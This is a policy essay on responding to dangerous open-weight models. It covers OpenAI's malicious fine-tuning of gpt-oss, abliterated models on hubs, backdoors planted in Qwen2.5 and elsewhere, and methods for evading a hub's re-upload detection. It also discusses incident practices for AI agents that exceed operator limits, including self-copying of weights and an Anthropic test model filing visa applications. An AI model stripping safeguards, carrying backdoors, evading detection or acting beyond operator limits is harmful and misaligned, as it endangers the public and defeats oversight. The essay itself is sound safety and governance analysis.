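OpenAI delayed the release of gpt-oss in July 2025 for further safety testing, according to *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel). *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the main experiment, in which researchers at OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could before anyone else had the chance. Until then, developers had mostly reported how often a new open model refused unsafe requests, which reveals little about what the model can do once someone has removed the refusals.

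OpenAI researchers applied a method they called malicious fine-tuning to a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, while its general abilities held up. They then trained it further in biology and in cybersecurity.

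The imagined attacker had technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars, but could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. Few real groups have those skills and resources, and the researchers also had OpenAI's own training system.

For biology, OpenAI's researchers trained gpt-oss to use a web browser and gave it public and internal biology datasets. Early experiments had shown that it was weakest at finding errors in laboratory protocols, so they had another OpenAI model, o3, plant errors in protocols for it to find. They compared the trained model with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its High threshold for biology, and with the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

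| Biology test | Human expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with other open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge (multiple choice) | 80% | One point better | Similar to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA (finding errors in protocols) | 54% | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response (long answers on creating a threat) | About 20% | Worse | Too close to separate from any of the three |
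| TroubleshootingBench (52 questions on unpublished protocols) | Set from 12 biologists with PhDs | Worse | Significantly better |

The fine-tuned model beat the expert baseline on the long-answer test, where the released version scored zero because it refused to answer. It fell short of the experts at finding errors in protocols, even after training aimed at that skill. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, worked with OpenAI on four further tests. On average, the fine-tuned model performed about as well as o3 and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. Results varied enough between tests that no single gap, such as the 1.2 points cited in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, summarizes the comparison.

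Cybersecurity training achieved much less. The researchers trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text. On a separate set of professional-level challenges, the trained model scored slightly higher than the original, but within the margin of error, and remained behind o3. In simulated networks, where a model has to chain several attack steps, every model scored zero unless it received hints.

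Repeated attempts could make up for some of this weakness. Wallace and colleagues estimated from a fitted curve that gpt-oss would solve 75% of the professional challenges at least once, given 367 attempts at each. An attacker searching published source code for flaws could make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay hidden on a live network probably could not.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group, which reviews such evidence, concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach the High threshold in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Wallace and colleagues were somewhat more guarded on biology, writing that the release might add a small amount of new capability without significantly advancing the frontier.

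The comparison with other open models probably overstates how much gpt-oss added, because the researchers did not fine-tune the other models and so underestimated what an attacker could get from them. But they may also have underestimated gpt-oss itself. Their training sets were small, their tools were simple, and they did not try retraining it on the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data. Most of the tests were also harmless stand-ins for steps in an attack, and some had margins of error several points wide.

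Özcan and colleagues object more to the process than to the result, because OpenAI set its own standard, compared its model with other companies' models and decided on the release without outside oversight. SecureBio did contribute outside test evidence, which partly addresses the objection, but no outsider could have stopped the release. Özcan and colleagues add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks and presented no comparable evaluation, so a responder would have no worst-case result to start from for those models.

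### What a good result before release leaves open

Wallace and colleagues' conclusion applied to August 2025. They did not say what later finding would reverse it, who would receive that finding, or what OpenAI would do in response.

Better tools, larger datasets or a better training method could raise a model's scores after release, even if its weights stay the same. OpenAI recognises this in its governance framework, which treats a one-time test of a model's abilities as a lower bound on what real users may achieve. A "worst case" measured before release is therefore only the worst result that one team had produced by that date. David Krueger, a machine learning professor at Mila, a Canadian research institute, told Canada's House of Commons in 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

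A developer's assumptions about the attacker may also turn out to be wrong. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* proposes that developers describe attackers in advance by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Wallace and colleagues specified several of these, and assumed a skilled, well-funded attacker. If an evaluator found that a novice with a rented machine could get the same performance from gpt-oss, test scores might be no higher than before, but the risk would be far greater because many more people could do it. A company could make such a finding a trigger in its response plan.

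Judging each open model only by how much it adds to earlier ones can let risk build up over time. OpenAI gave extra weight to this comparison for gpt-oss because it had no meaningful way to intervene after release. If each new open model scored three points higher on a biology test than the best one before it, no single release would look significant, but after five releases open models would have gained 15 points. Wallace and colleagues warn about this problem and say that developers should consider absolute risk as well. This gradual increase also complicates a later response, because several companies would by then have published similar models and no one developer's plan would be enough.

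The study would still help OpenAI confirm an outsider's finding if the company kept its fine-tuned versions and test sets for comparison. But it does not cover what to do after that.

### When a closed model becomes an open one

Meta may soon have to apply its framework to a harder case. In April 2026 it concluded that "layered mitigations and deployment safeguards" had reduced catastrophic risks to acceptable levels for releasing its Muse Spark model in the Meta AI app (*Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, 2026). Some of those protections work only while Meta runs the model. For instance, Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes automated systems that monitor live traffic for unexpected problems.

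Meta then returned to open releases. On 10 August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, a family of models small enough to run on a laptop (Nolan, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, 2026). It also promised to release the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks (Ars Technica, *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot*, 2026).

Traffic monitoring would not cover downloaded copies of Muse Spark 1.2, so Meta could not simply reuse the April conclusion. In its framework, Meta gives a move from closed deployment to open release as an example of a change that requires an updated risk report, and says that the same standards apply to both. This requirement is useful because it takes effect while Meta can still decide against publishing the weights.

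### Passing the work to the people who run the models

Microsoft and NVIDIA have put much of their public effort into advising companies that use open-weight models. Their joint guidance sorts the risks into 30 types. According to Help Net Security, it recommends that organisations check a model's cryptographic signature to confirm that they received the file the developer published, and that they record the model's integrity as an unresolved risk if it has no signature.

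Signature checks would help with one kind of incident, in which someone tampers with a released model. The security firm ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using a public dataset and a rented graphics processor. Inside a coding tool, the altered model leaked a project's credentials as soon as it encountered its trigger. Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a backdoor in another experiment by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters. Behavioural tests could easily miss either alteration, whereas a signature check would show at once that the file was not the original.

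A developer that learned of such a backdoor could announce which copies were affected. Most people running those copies would replace them voluntarily, because they are the victims. Someone planning an attack with the altered copy of Model X could not be counted on to do the same. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. According to CBS News, the companies acknowledged "real and distinct risks" and argued that openness allows people to find and fix vulnerabilities. That argument is strongest when the people running the model want the fix.

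## Do model hubs have a response plan?

Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022) let it remove any model it has a concern about "at any time, at our sole discretion." But under its content policy, whether a model is allowed depends mostly on what it was built to do and whether it breaks the law. Model X, the invented example from earlier sections, passes both tests because its developer built it for ordinary uses and nobody is known to have misused it. To remove it, Hugging Face would have to rely on a catch-all clause that sets no criteria or procedure.

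### The steps between listing and removal

Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* (2023) lists four steps the company considers when users flag a model as high risk. The company can make the model less visible in its trending lists and feeds. It can ask the owner to make the model private or to turn on gating, which requires people to meet conditions before they download the files. It can also disable access itself.

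Two of these steps are only requests. A company worried about its reputation would probably agree to them, but the pseudonymous uploader of the altered Model X could ignore them. Hugging Face would then have to choose between making the copy harder to find and blocking all access to it, unless it imposed gating itself.

Labels do even less to keep a file away from someone who wants it. An owner can tag a model "Not For All Audiences", but visitors can dismiss the resulting pop-up with one click. The pop-up protects people from material they don't want to see.

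Disabling a model is also safer than deleting it. Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, found that some cloud catalogues and open-source projects fetched Hugging Face models by name even after the original owner had deleted or transferred them. It warned that attackers could exploit this to run their own code on services such as Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry and Google's Vertex AI. If Hugging Face deleted Model X and somebody else could claim the name, the deletion might cause a second incident. A disabled page keeps the name occupied and tells visitors what happened.

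Hugging Face's reporting system is poorly suited to dangerous capabilities. According to its *Moderation* page, a user who reports a model chooses between an ethical issue, a legal issue, a model that doesn't work, and "other". The site then opens a public discussion. This gives the owner a fair chance to reply to most complaints, but in the case of the altered Model X, it would point visitors to the dangerous file and warn the uploader before anyone had saved the evidence.

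Copyright holders have a clearer way to complain. They write to a dedicated address, the uploader can file a counter-notification, and the claimant then has 14 US business days to take legal action, according to the policy text archived by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. An evaluator with evidence about a weapon would need a similar process, but private and much faster.

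### Why blocking re-uploads is difficult

After disabling a file, a hub could try to stop people from uploading it again. The simplest method uses a cryptographic hash, a short string that a program calculates from a file's contents. Identical files always produce the same hash, so the hub can keep a list of banned hashes and refuse any upload that matches. But changing even one bit produces a completely different hash, so someone could get past the list by adding a millionth to one of Model X's billions of weights, which wouldn't change how the model behaves.

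A hub could look for partial matches instead. Hugging Face already uses a related technique, content-addressable deduplication, to save storage space. It identifies pieces of data by their contents, so identical pieces need to be stored only once. Suppose Model X is a 16-gigabyte file containing 8 billion weights of two bytes each, and the hub divides it into 250,000 chunks of 64,000 bytes. Changing one weight changes only one chunk, so the other 249,999 still match.

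An uploader who knows this can prevent every match by changing one weight in each chunk, which alters only 250,000 of the 8 billion weights, or about 0.003%. Many people would defeat the check without meaning to, since fine-tuning usually shifts most of the weights a little and compression rewrites them at lower precision.

Comparing the weights themselves works better. A program can treat the weights of two models as long lists of numbers, *w* and *v*, and calculate their cosine similarity, (*w* · *v*) / (|*w*| |*v*|). The result is 1 for identical lists and close to 0 for models that different teams trained from scratch. If an uploader adds random noise about 1% as large as the weights, every chunk changes, but the similarity is still about 1/√(1 + 0.01²), or 0.99995.

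An uploader can evade this check by reordering the units inside a layer. This doesn't change the model's answers, but the two lists no longer line up unless the hub first works out the new order. The search would also be large. A November 2026 scan counted 226,310 repositories in GGUF, a common format for compressed models, holding 2.56 petabytes of weights, according to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026). Sampling a few layers from each model would reduce the work considerably.

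A more serious limitation is that similarity scores can show that a model derives from Model X but not whether it is dangerous. A version adapted for medical notes would score almost as close to the original as the version that helps attackers. The hub would therefore have to test each derivative's behaviour or remove the whole family, including thousands of copies that lawful users depend on.

### What the published rules cover

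The table shows how the relevant Hugging Face and GitHub rules apply to the altered copy of Model X, assuming its uploader describes it as an unrestricted research model.

| Rule | What triggers it | Does it cover the altered Model X? |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face: content designed to damage systems or gain unauthorised access | The purpose of the content | Only if the uploader built or advertised it for attacks |
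| Hugging Face: content that attempts to transmit or generate malicious code | What the content does | Arguably, if the danger is in cybersecurity |
| Hugging Face: uploaders must reduce the risk that content "could be used to generate" child abuse or pro-terror material | Possible use | Perhaps, if weapons instructions count as pro-terror material |
| Hugging Face: other content, as machine learning advances | The company's own assessment | Yes, at its discretion |
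| GitHub: support for unlawful attacks that are causing technical harm | An active attack, with no earlier dual-use purpose | No, because nobody knows of an attack |
| GitHub: AI tools for abuse imagery or extremist propaganda | Design, promotion and context | No |

The second rule in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* is the hardest to interpret. Almost any capable coding model will write malicious code on request once somebody removes its refusals. Read literally, the rule could cover most of the altered coding models on the site, but Hugging Face clearly doesn't apply it that way.

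The third rule is unusual because it concerns what a model could do, whatever its uploader intended. ConductAtlas lists it as a duty on Australian users. A hub can therefore write a rule about capability, but this one covers only two kinds of material and makes the uploader, who is the person creating the danger, responsible for complying.

The remaining clause is a catch-all. ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation* quotes Hugging Face as reserving the right to moderate other content "in response to evolving challenges posed by advancements in Machine Learning". The clause names consent as a core value but gives no criteria, notice period or procedure. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) explains that consent mainly concerns what users see and how the site represents people's identities. Consent is a useful test for a model that imitates a singer's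 voice, but it gives the staff little help with Model X, whose danger depends on what an unknown attacker might do with it.

GitHub's rules are more permissive. They explicitly allow dual-use content, meaning material with both harmful and legitimate uses, because security researchers learn from publishing malware and exploits. In rare cases of very widespread abuse, GitHub may restrict a particular copy to disrupt an attack in progress. Its rule on AI tools covers projects that encourage abuse imagery or violent extremist propaganda, and GitHub considers how the owner has configured and marketed the project. The abliteration program Heretic, which is on GitHub, would probably fall outside that rule because its developer presents it as a tool for removing refusals in general.

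Removal statistics would show how often Hugging Face uses its discretion. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report on their moderation, and in its *2024 DSA Response* (2024), Hugging Face asked for a version of the reports that is easier to read than a raw data file. Journalists, security researchers and Hugging Face itself revealed the individual cases below.

### What Hugging Face has removed

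In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, published GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from 4chan's politics board. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an AI safety researcher, publicly alerted a Hugging Face researcher on 3 June, according to The Gradient. After an internal debate, Hugging Face kept the model up but disabled the widget that let visitors try it. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, explained that the model came with clear warnings and that researchers could learn from it, according to a report in the AI Incident Database.

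The company then changed its mind and blocked all downloads indefinitely, The Algorithmic Bridge reports. It had been working out its options while people were still downloading the model. By the time of the block, users had downloaded it more than 1,000 times, according to AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber's language model prank*. Hugging Face described the case as unprecedented and tried to design gating that would admit only researchers. Critics had suggested copying medical databases, where applicants describe their project and sign an agreement before they see any data.

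GPT-4chan is a weak precedent for Model X. Critics objected to the hateful text it produced and the purpose behind it, but nobody showed that it gave users a new ability. One defender on Hugging Face's *ykilcher/gpt-4chan* discussion page challenged critics to name a harm that people couldn't already cause with GPT-2 or GPT-J, two earlier open models. The staff had no agreed way to answer this question about uplift.

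The closest recent case involves cyberattacks. In early October 2026, according to Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026), Hugging Face took down an altered version of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 with "abliterated for offensive cyber" in its name. In November the same uploader, Audnai, still offered another abliterated GLM-5.3 to users who accepted certain conditions, and advertised that it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. A different account offered a GLM-5.3 derivative "built for offensive cybersecurity" and claimed to have tested it on writing keyloggers and ransomware. Hugging Face didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

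From the outside, the removal looks like a judgement about marketing, but the second account's model stayed up, which suggests that Hugging Face didn't apply even that standard consistently. The removed model's abilities come largely from GLM-5.3 itself, so taking down one derivative with an alarming name does little to make them less available. Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic found in September that GLM-5.3 could write working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts, and that it complied with every harmful request in a separate test after the researchers had removed its safety restrictions.

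Hugging Face has a simpler job when a file can harm the person who downloads it. In May 2026 the security firm HiddenLayer found password-stealing malware in a repository that imitated an OpenAI release. Hugging Face removed it after more than 200,000 recorded downloads, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). In November a researcher found five models that hid malicious code. Users had downloaded them 2,428 times, and Hugging Face disabled all five. Faisal reports that one copy was still available on Ollama the day after the researcher published the findings.

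Nobody disputes that a hub should remove a hidden trojan, but when one site removed one, it stayed available on the other. A response to Model X would need a named contact at every site that hosts the file, including Ollama and ModelScope, Alibaba's hub.

AI Forensics, a European research group, tested nine image-editing tools on Hugging Face and found that seven produced fake nude images without any attempt to bypass their safeguards (OECD, *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes*, 2026). *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that the European Commission said it was examining the findings. Outsiders tested what these tools could do, much as the evaluator does with Model X. The cases differ because regulators already had laws about the images, while the altered Model X has so far produced nothing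 outside a test.

### How many altered models are on the site

Hugging Face listed about 600 abliterated models in 2024 and more than 6,000 in 2026, according to NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. Stokel-Walker gives more than 6,500 for July 2026, including models tagged "uncensored" or "heretic". A later CBS News search, which matched a word in the listing, returned more than 8,000. All three counts depend on how uploaders label their models, so they miss altered models without a label and can count several repackaged versions of the same model.

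ThreatDown, a security company, found that users downloaded more than 6,000 such models a total of 22 million times in 30 days. These figures don't show how many of the models are capable enough to be dangerous.

The tenfold rise still means that a hub needs a rule for deciding which models to test first. In 2024 a small team could perhaps have looked at each of 600 models, but there are now more than 6,000, with new ones every day. Staff could sensibly start with the size of the original model and its scores on hazardous tasks, since removing the refusals from a weak model adds little risk.

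### Who decides after Nvidia's purchase

Nvidia agreed on 3 September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The site hosts more than three million models and has 18 million users, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia over $13 billion Hugging Face* reports that the companies expect to complete the deal in the first half of 2027. Until then, Hugging Face's managers would presumably decide what to do about Model X.

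Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has promised that Hugging Face will continue to support models "from every model builder" and that users won't need Nvidia's hardware. These promises address the fear that Nvidia will favour its own products, but they don't cover who would decide to remove a dangerous model, or whether Hugging Face's staff could do so without asking the parent company.

Nvidia's ownership could help Hugging Face run its own tests on suspect models, so that it depends less on what developers say about their models. Large tests need computing power, which Nvidia has. The company says its engineers and infrastructure can improve safety and model evaluation on the platform, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia acquires Hugging Face for $12.93 billion*.

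Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face would also create conflicts of interest. Nvidia has published more than 500 models on the site, and it sells chips to many of the companies whose models compete with them. If Hugging Face removed a competitor's model on thin evidence, or left up one of Nvidia's own, the decision could look commercial. The US Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, according to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. The inquiry concerns competition, but the same control would matter in an emergency involving a harmful model.

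Nvidia's purchase may change Hugging Face's structure more than its attitude. Business Standard's *Nvidia's $12.9 billion Hugging Face bet is about more than AI models* notes that both companies signed the July 2026 letter, which opposed broad restrictions on open weights and favoured targeted safeguards. A written procedure for suspending a particular model would fit that position well.

### Should hubs act on their own judgement?

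The main reason to let hubs suspend models is speed. A hub can stop downloads under its existing terms without waiting for a court or a regulator, and it can reverse the suspension if the finding turns out to be wrong. It also has upload records that everyone else would have to request. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could strip a model's safeguards themselves, but that distributing models without safeguards to everyone, with no restrictions, is different.

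The first argument against this freedom is how hubs have used it so far. Hugging Face removed several models that generated songs in the voice of the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, but kept similar ones of Joe Biden, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*. A co-founder justified one removal partly by citing the terms of a separate piece of software. Uploaders and businesses that build products on a hosted model can't plan around decisions like these. They can complain or go to an outside dispute body, but only after the hub has acted.

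Hub staff may also be poor judges of uplift. They can read a model's description in minutes, but testing uplift properly takes specialists and far more time. Under pressure, they are likely to judge a model by its name and publicity, so an uploader can avoid scrutiny by choosing a duller name.

Some people need unrestricted models for good reasons. Safeguards on commercial models hampered Hugging Face's own investigators during the July 2026 intrusion. Weidmann, who created Heretic, objects more broadly to a few companies deciding what everyone else may ask. NPR reports that he is working to keep his tool available in case platforms remove abliterated models. A broad ban would therefore probably push some of these models to sites with fewer rules and worse records.

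Civitai, a site for sharing AI models, banned models of real people under pressure from payment companies and gave uploaders a short time before removing the models. Users organised on the chat service Discord and copied the models to Hugging Face, where 404 Media found more than 5,000 of them. As Civitai's ban shows, a hub's decisions about what to remove may partly reflect the judgement of the companies that handle its payments.

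These objections are stronger against permanent removal than against a short suspension. Hugging Face could block downloads of the altered Model X for a few days while an AI safety institute or another laboratory repeated the evaluator's test, and then restore it or publish the reasons for removing it. Lawful users would lose little if the alarm was false. But the suspension would have to begin before the announcement, because advance notice would let people save copies, as Civitai's users did.

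## Do governments and AI safety institutes have a response plan?

The United States and China have national emergency plans, and both have begun to write guidance for AI incidents. Most of this guidance is written for AI systems that somebody still runs and can switch off. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), deals directly with published weights, but it is advice for developers and does not assign an official to lead a response.

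The table shows how six documents would apply to Model X on day 40. By then, an outside evaluator has found that an altered copy of the model gives untrained people serious help, but nobody knows of an attack.

| Document | What it covers | Who has to act | Does it fit Model X on day 40? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National Cyber Incident Response Plan (2016, draft update 2024) | Serious cyber incidents | Federal agencies | Barely, because no computer system is under attack |
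| US key practices for AI incidents (October 2026) | AI agents that break their operator's limits during training or testing | The organisation running the agent | No |
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Safety incidents at large AI developers | The developer, within 24 hours if people's lives are in imminent danger | Only if the danger counts as imminent |
| EU Code of Practice (July 2025) | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | Companies that sign it | Probably not until the model causes harm |
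| China's emergency guidelines for generative AI (September 2025) | Ten categories of security incident | Companies that offer AI services | Mainly for hosted copies |
| UK AISI's advice | Risks from open-weight models | Developers | Yes, but it sets no trigger for action |

### American plans for cyberattacks

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a draft update of the US cyber incident plan in December 2024 and took public comments until February 2025. According to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *ΗΠΑ* (2026), a Greek account of reporting by Newsweek, the draft describes how agencies would coordinate during a serious incident and grades incidents on six levels. Level 0, "White", covers unconfirmed or insignificant incidents. Level 2, "Yellow", covers incidents that may have wider consequences, and level 5, "Black", covers imminent threats to critical infrastructure,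 the stability of the government or people's lives.

The evaluator's message about Model X would start at White because nobody has confirmed it. If a second laboratory repeated the result, one official could reasonably choose Yellow while another argued for a level close to Black because lives might be at stake. The scale grades the harm officials expect from an event, but the only event so far is the discovery about Model X. A plan for dangerous models would need its own rule for turning a test result into a level.

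CISA warned in 2022 that the first two days after a cyberattack could bring confusion, communication problems and lost digital evidence. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats* that the agency has since written internal guidance on what senior officials need to know about major risks, national preparedness and the agency's own ability to respond. Staff who know in advance what their superiors will ask should lose less time in those two days. For Model X, though, the hub and the evaluator would have most of the answers.

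According to MeriTalk's *Federal CISO*, the council of federal chief information security officers was preparing its second government-wide tabletop exercise in October 2026, in which officials talk through a hypothetical emergency. These officers protect the agencies' own networks, so an exercise in which attackers used an open-weight model would test those defences, but not who contacts a model hub or what happens if the hub declines to remove the file.

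### Does a dangerous model count as an incident?

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the government to build AI into its existing doctrine for incident response. It assigned NIST to work with industry so that response teams' standards and equipment would cover AI. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at a workshop in May 2026, describes NIST's early thinking and proposes two categories of incident.

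They call attacks on AI systems "AI cybersecurity incidents" and borrow the definition from a playbook by the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, CISA's partnership with companies. The definition covers any occurrence that jeopardises, "without lawful authority", the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, including model theft and poisoned training data. If thieves had stolen the weights of Model X and posted them online, that would have counted as an incident immediately. The developer's deliberate release does not count, even though the same people would end up with the same file.

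"AI-induced incidents" are those in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system has caused harm. Raunak and Cihon's examples include using a model to help make a biological weapon, and distilling a model (training a new one on its outputs) to produce an abliterated or uncensored version. So NIST staff already have models like the altered Model X in mind. But the working definition requires harm, and on day 40 the altered copy has caused none. The distillation example doesn't mention harm, so it is unclear whether making an uncensored model counts as an incident. If it did, the thousands of abliterated models on Hugging Face would all be incidents, and the term would do little to help decide what is urgent.

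NIST has since published a road map, Internal Report 8621. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency plans to update its main incident response guide, by Nelson and colleagues, and is considering two parts. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and a "possible" Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. Model X would fall under Part B, which is less certain than Part A.

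The workshop drew more than 400 participants. According to MeriTalk, they stressed that responders need to see into deployed systems, have useful evidence, and know which company is responsible for what. Nobody can see into private copies of an open-weight model, so a Part B that relied on this would work only for hosted copies. Evidence and responsibility are easier to handle, because hubs, hosts and developers could agree on them in advance. NIST also proposes a standing community of experts and tabletop exercises, and a Model X scenario would suit the exercises well.

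### The October 2026 practices

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of "super intelligence", the term US agencies must now use for AI. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that NIST presented the practices as progress on the Action Plan's recommendation. They are the most detailed federal guidance so far on responding to incidents caused by an AI system, but they mostly address a different problem from open weights.

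The practices deal with an "SI control incident", in which one or more AI agents take significant "uninstructed" actions that break their operator's limits. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary told the agent to do it. An attacker who asks the altered Model X for malware has instructed it, so the definition excludes this misuse, however much damage it does. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that the actions of a deliberately backdoored model also count as instructed, which excludes the backdoored versions of open models that security firms have built as demonstrations.

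CISA said the guidance was meant particularly for agents that are not yet deployed and for other "high-risk, non-public systems", according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. A company that releases open weights could therefore follow all ten practices until the day it uploads them. The practices include monitoring the channels through which an agent might copy its own weights or run without monitoring, but an open release lets anyone copy the weights and run the model unmonitored.

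Several of the practices would still help with Model X if someone adapted them:

- **Receiving reports.** The agencies recommend a channel for warnings from outside, which would keep the evaluator's message out of a general support inbox.
- **Keeping evidence.** They advise saving weights, intermediate versions and time-stamped logs. A hub could save the altered file and its upload records before disabling the page.
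- **Checking the facts.** People should verify the main findings, with a cross-check by AI models from a different family. A copy of Model X should not help to judge whether Model X is dangerous.
- **Looking for similar cases.** Operators should investigate related agents for the same fault, much as a hub would need to test related derivatives.

The containment and recovery steps don't carry over to open-weight models because they all require the operator to control the system. These steps include automatic shutdown, pausing similar agents, and confirming that every control works before a restart.

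The definition of a "near-miss" may be the most useful idea for open weights. It covers an event that did not become a control incident but presented a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one". A similar category for misuse would cover the evaluator's finding. Responders could then open a case once a serious risk was confirmed, without waiting for an attack or treating every uncensored model as an emergency. NIST could add such a category to Part B, though its stated plans do not include one. ExecutiveGov reports that later phases of the October work may again address the training and evaluation of agents.

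Lawyers writing in National Law Review expect the voluntary practices to become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably. That could push companies to adopt them faster than any regulator would. But a court would find little in them about what developers of open-weight models should do after release.

### Who would take the lead in Washington?

A decision about Model X would most likely fall to President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October 2026, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology. That period ends in mid-February 2027. According to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026), the task force has no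 statutory authority. Its first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules.

The government has assigned some of the work. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, will build a system through which AI companies give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The president's science advisers will write a report on AI risk that covers biosecurity and dual-use applications, the category Model X would probably fall into. Scott Kupor, who also helps to lead the task force, said in October that contingency plans would be made across agencies, which suggests that the government did not yet have a complete set.

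The warning system fits closed models better than open ones, whose developers can't see what people do with private copies. For Model X, the evaluator knows about the danger first and the hub can find out next, so if the system accepts reports only from AI companies, the warning would arrive late or not at all. The task force's first case also concerned control, because an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications.

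Law enforcement has a clearer point of contact. On 13 October Attorney General Todd Blanche created a Justice Department task force on criminals, fraudsters and foreign state actors who misuse advanced AI. It includes the FBI and is the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. Prosecutors should tell the task force about AI-related cases when it asks, but they don't have to if public safety is in imminent danger or evidence might disappear. The task force would be most useful after somebody had used the altered copy of Model X in a crime, which may not have happened by day 40.

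Some of the government's planning may be secret. In August 2026 the White House announced a framework for evaluating advanced AI but decided not to publish it (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #79*). One reason to keep such a document private is that published test thresholds could show attackers which abilities officials worry about. But hubs and hosting firms can't prepare for a role they haven't read about. A government could publish the contact points and the order of steps and keep the thresholds private.

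### The state of CAISSI

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), AISI's US counterpart, would be the natural body to check the evaluator's finding, but it is in poor condition to do so. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). That puts AISI's budget at about $80 million. In April 2026 CAISSI's director was fired within days of being hired. The replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISSI's parent institute is now also its acting director.

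CAISSI has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear that the administration could alter or mute findings to suit the AI industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money.

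A direct line to the White House could get a finding about Model X to senior officials within hours, while an independent agency might spend days going through its department. But the responders also have to persuade people who don't work for the president, starting with a hub in another country. If Model X came from a Chinese company, and CAISSI reported to the White House and called the model dangerous without publishing evidence, the company could easily dismiss the finding as trade policy. A second institute could help by repeating the test on its own copy of the weights.

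The Associated Press notes that AI companies can limit outside evaluation firms' access or do without their evaluations, but they cannot cut off a tester who has downloaded the model. A small public laboratory could therefore specialise in the most capable open models and prepare tests for them in advance, regardless of what large companies arrange for their closed models.

### What a 2024 study asked for

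*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) examined how well the US federal government could detect, prevent and respond to national security threats from AI. It compared the task with counter-terrorism, pandemic preparedness and cybersecurity, where governments prepare for urgent threats without knowing their exact form or likelihood. Health agencies, for example, can decide who runs the laboratory and who briefs the minister without being able to predict the next virus. This answers a common objection to planning for AI incidents, that nobody can predict which model will be dangerous or how.

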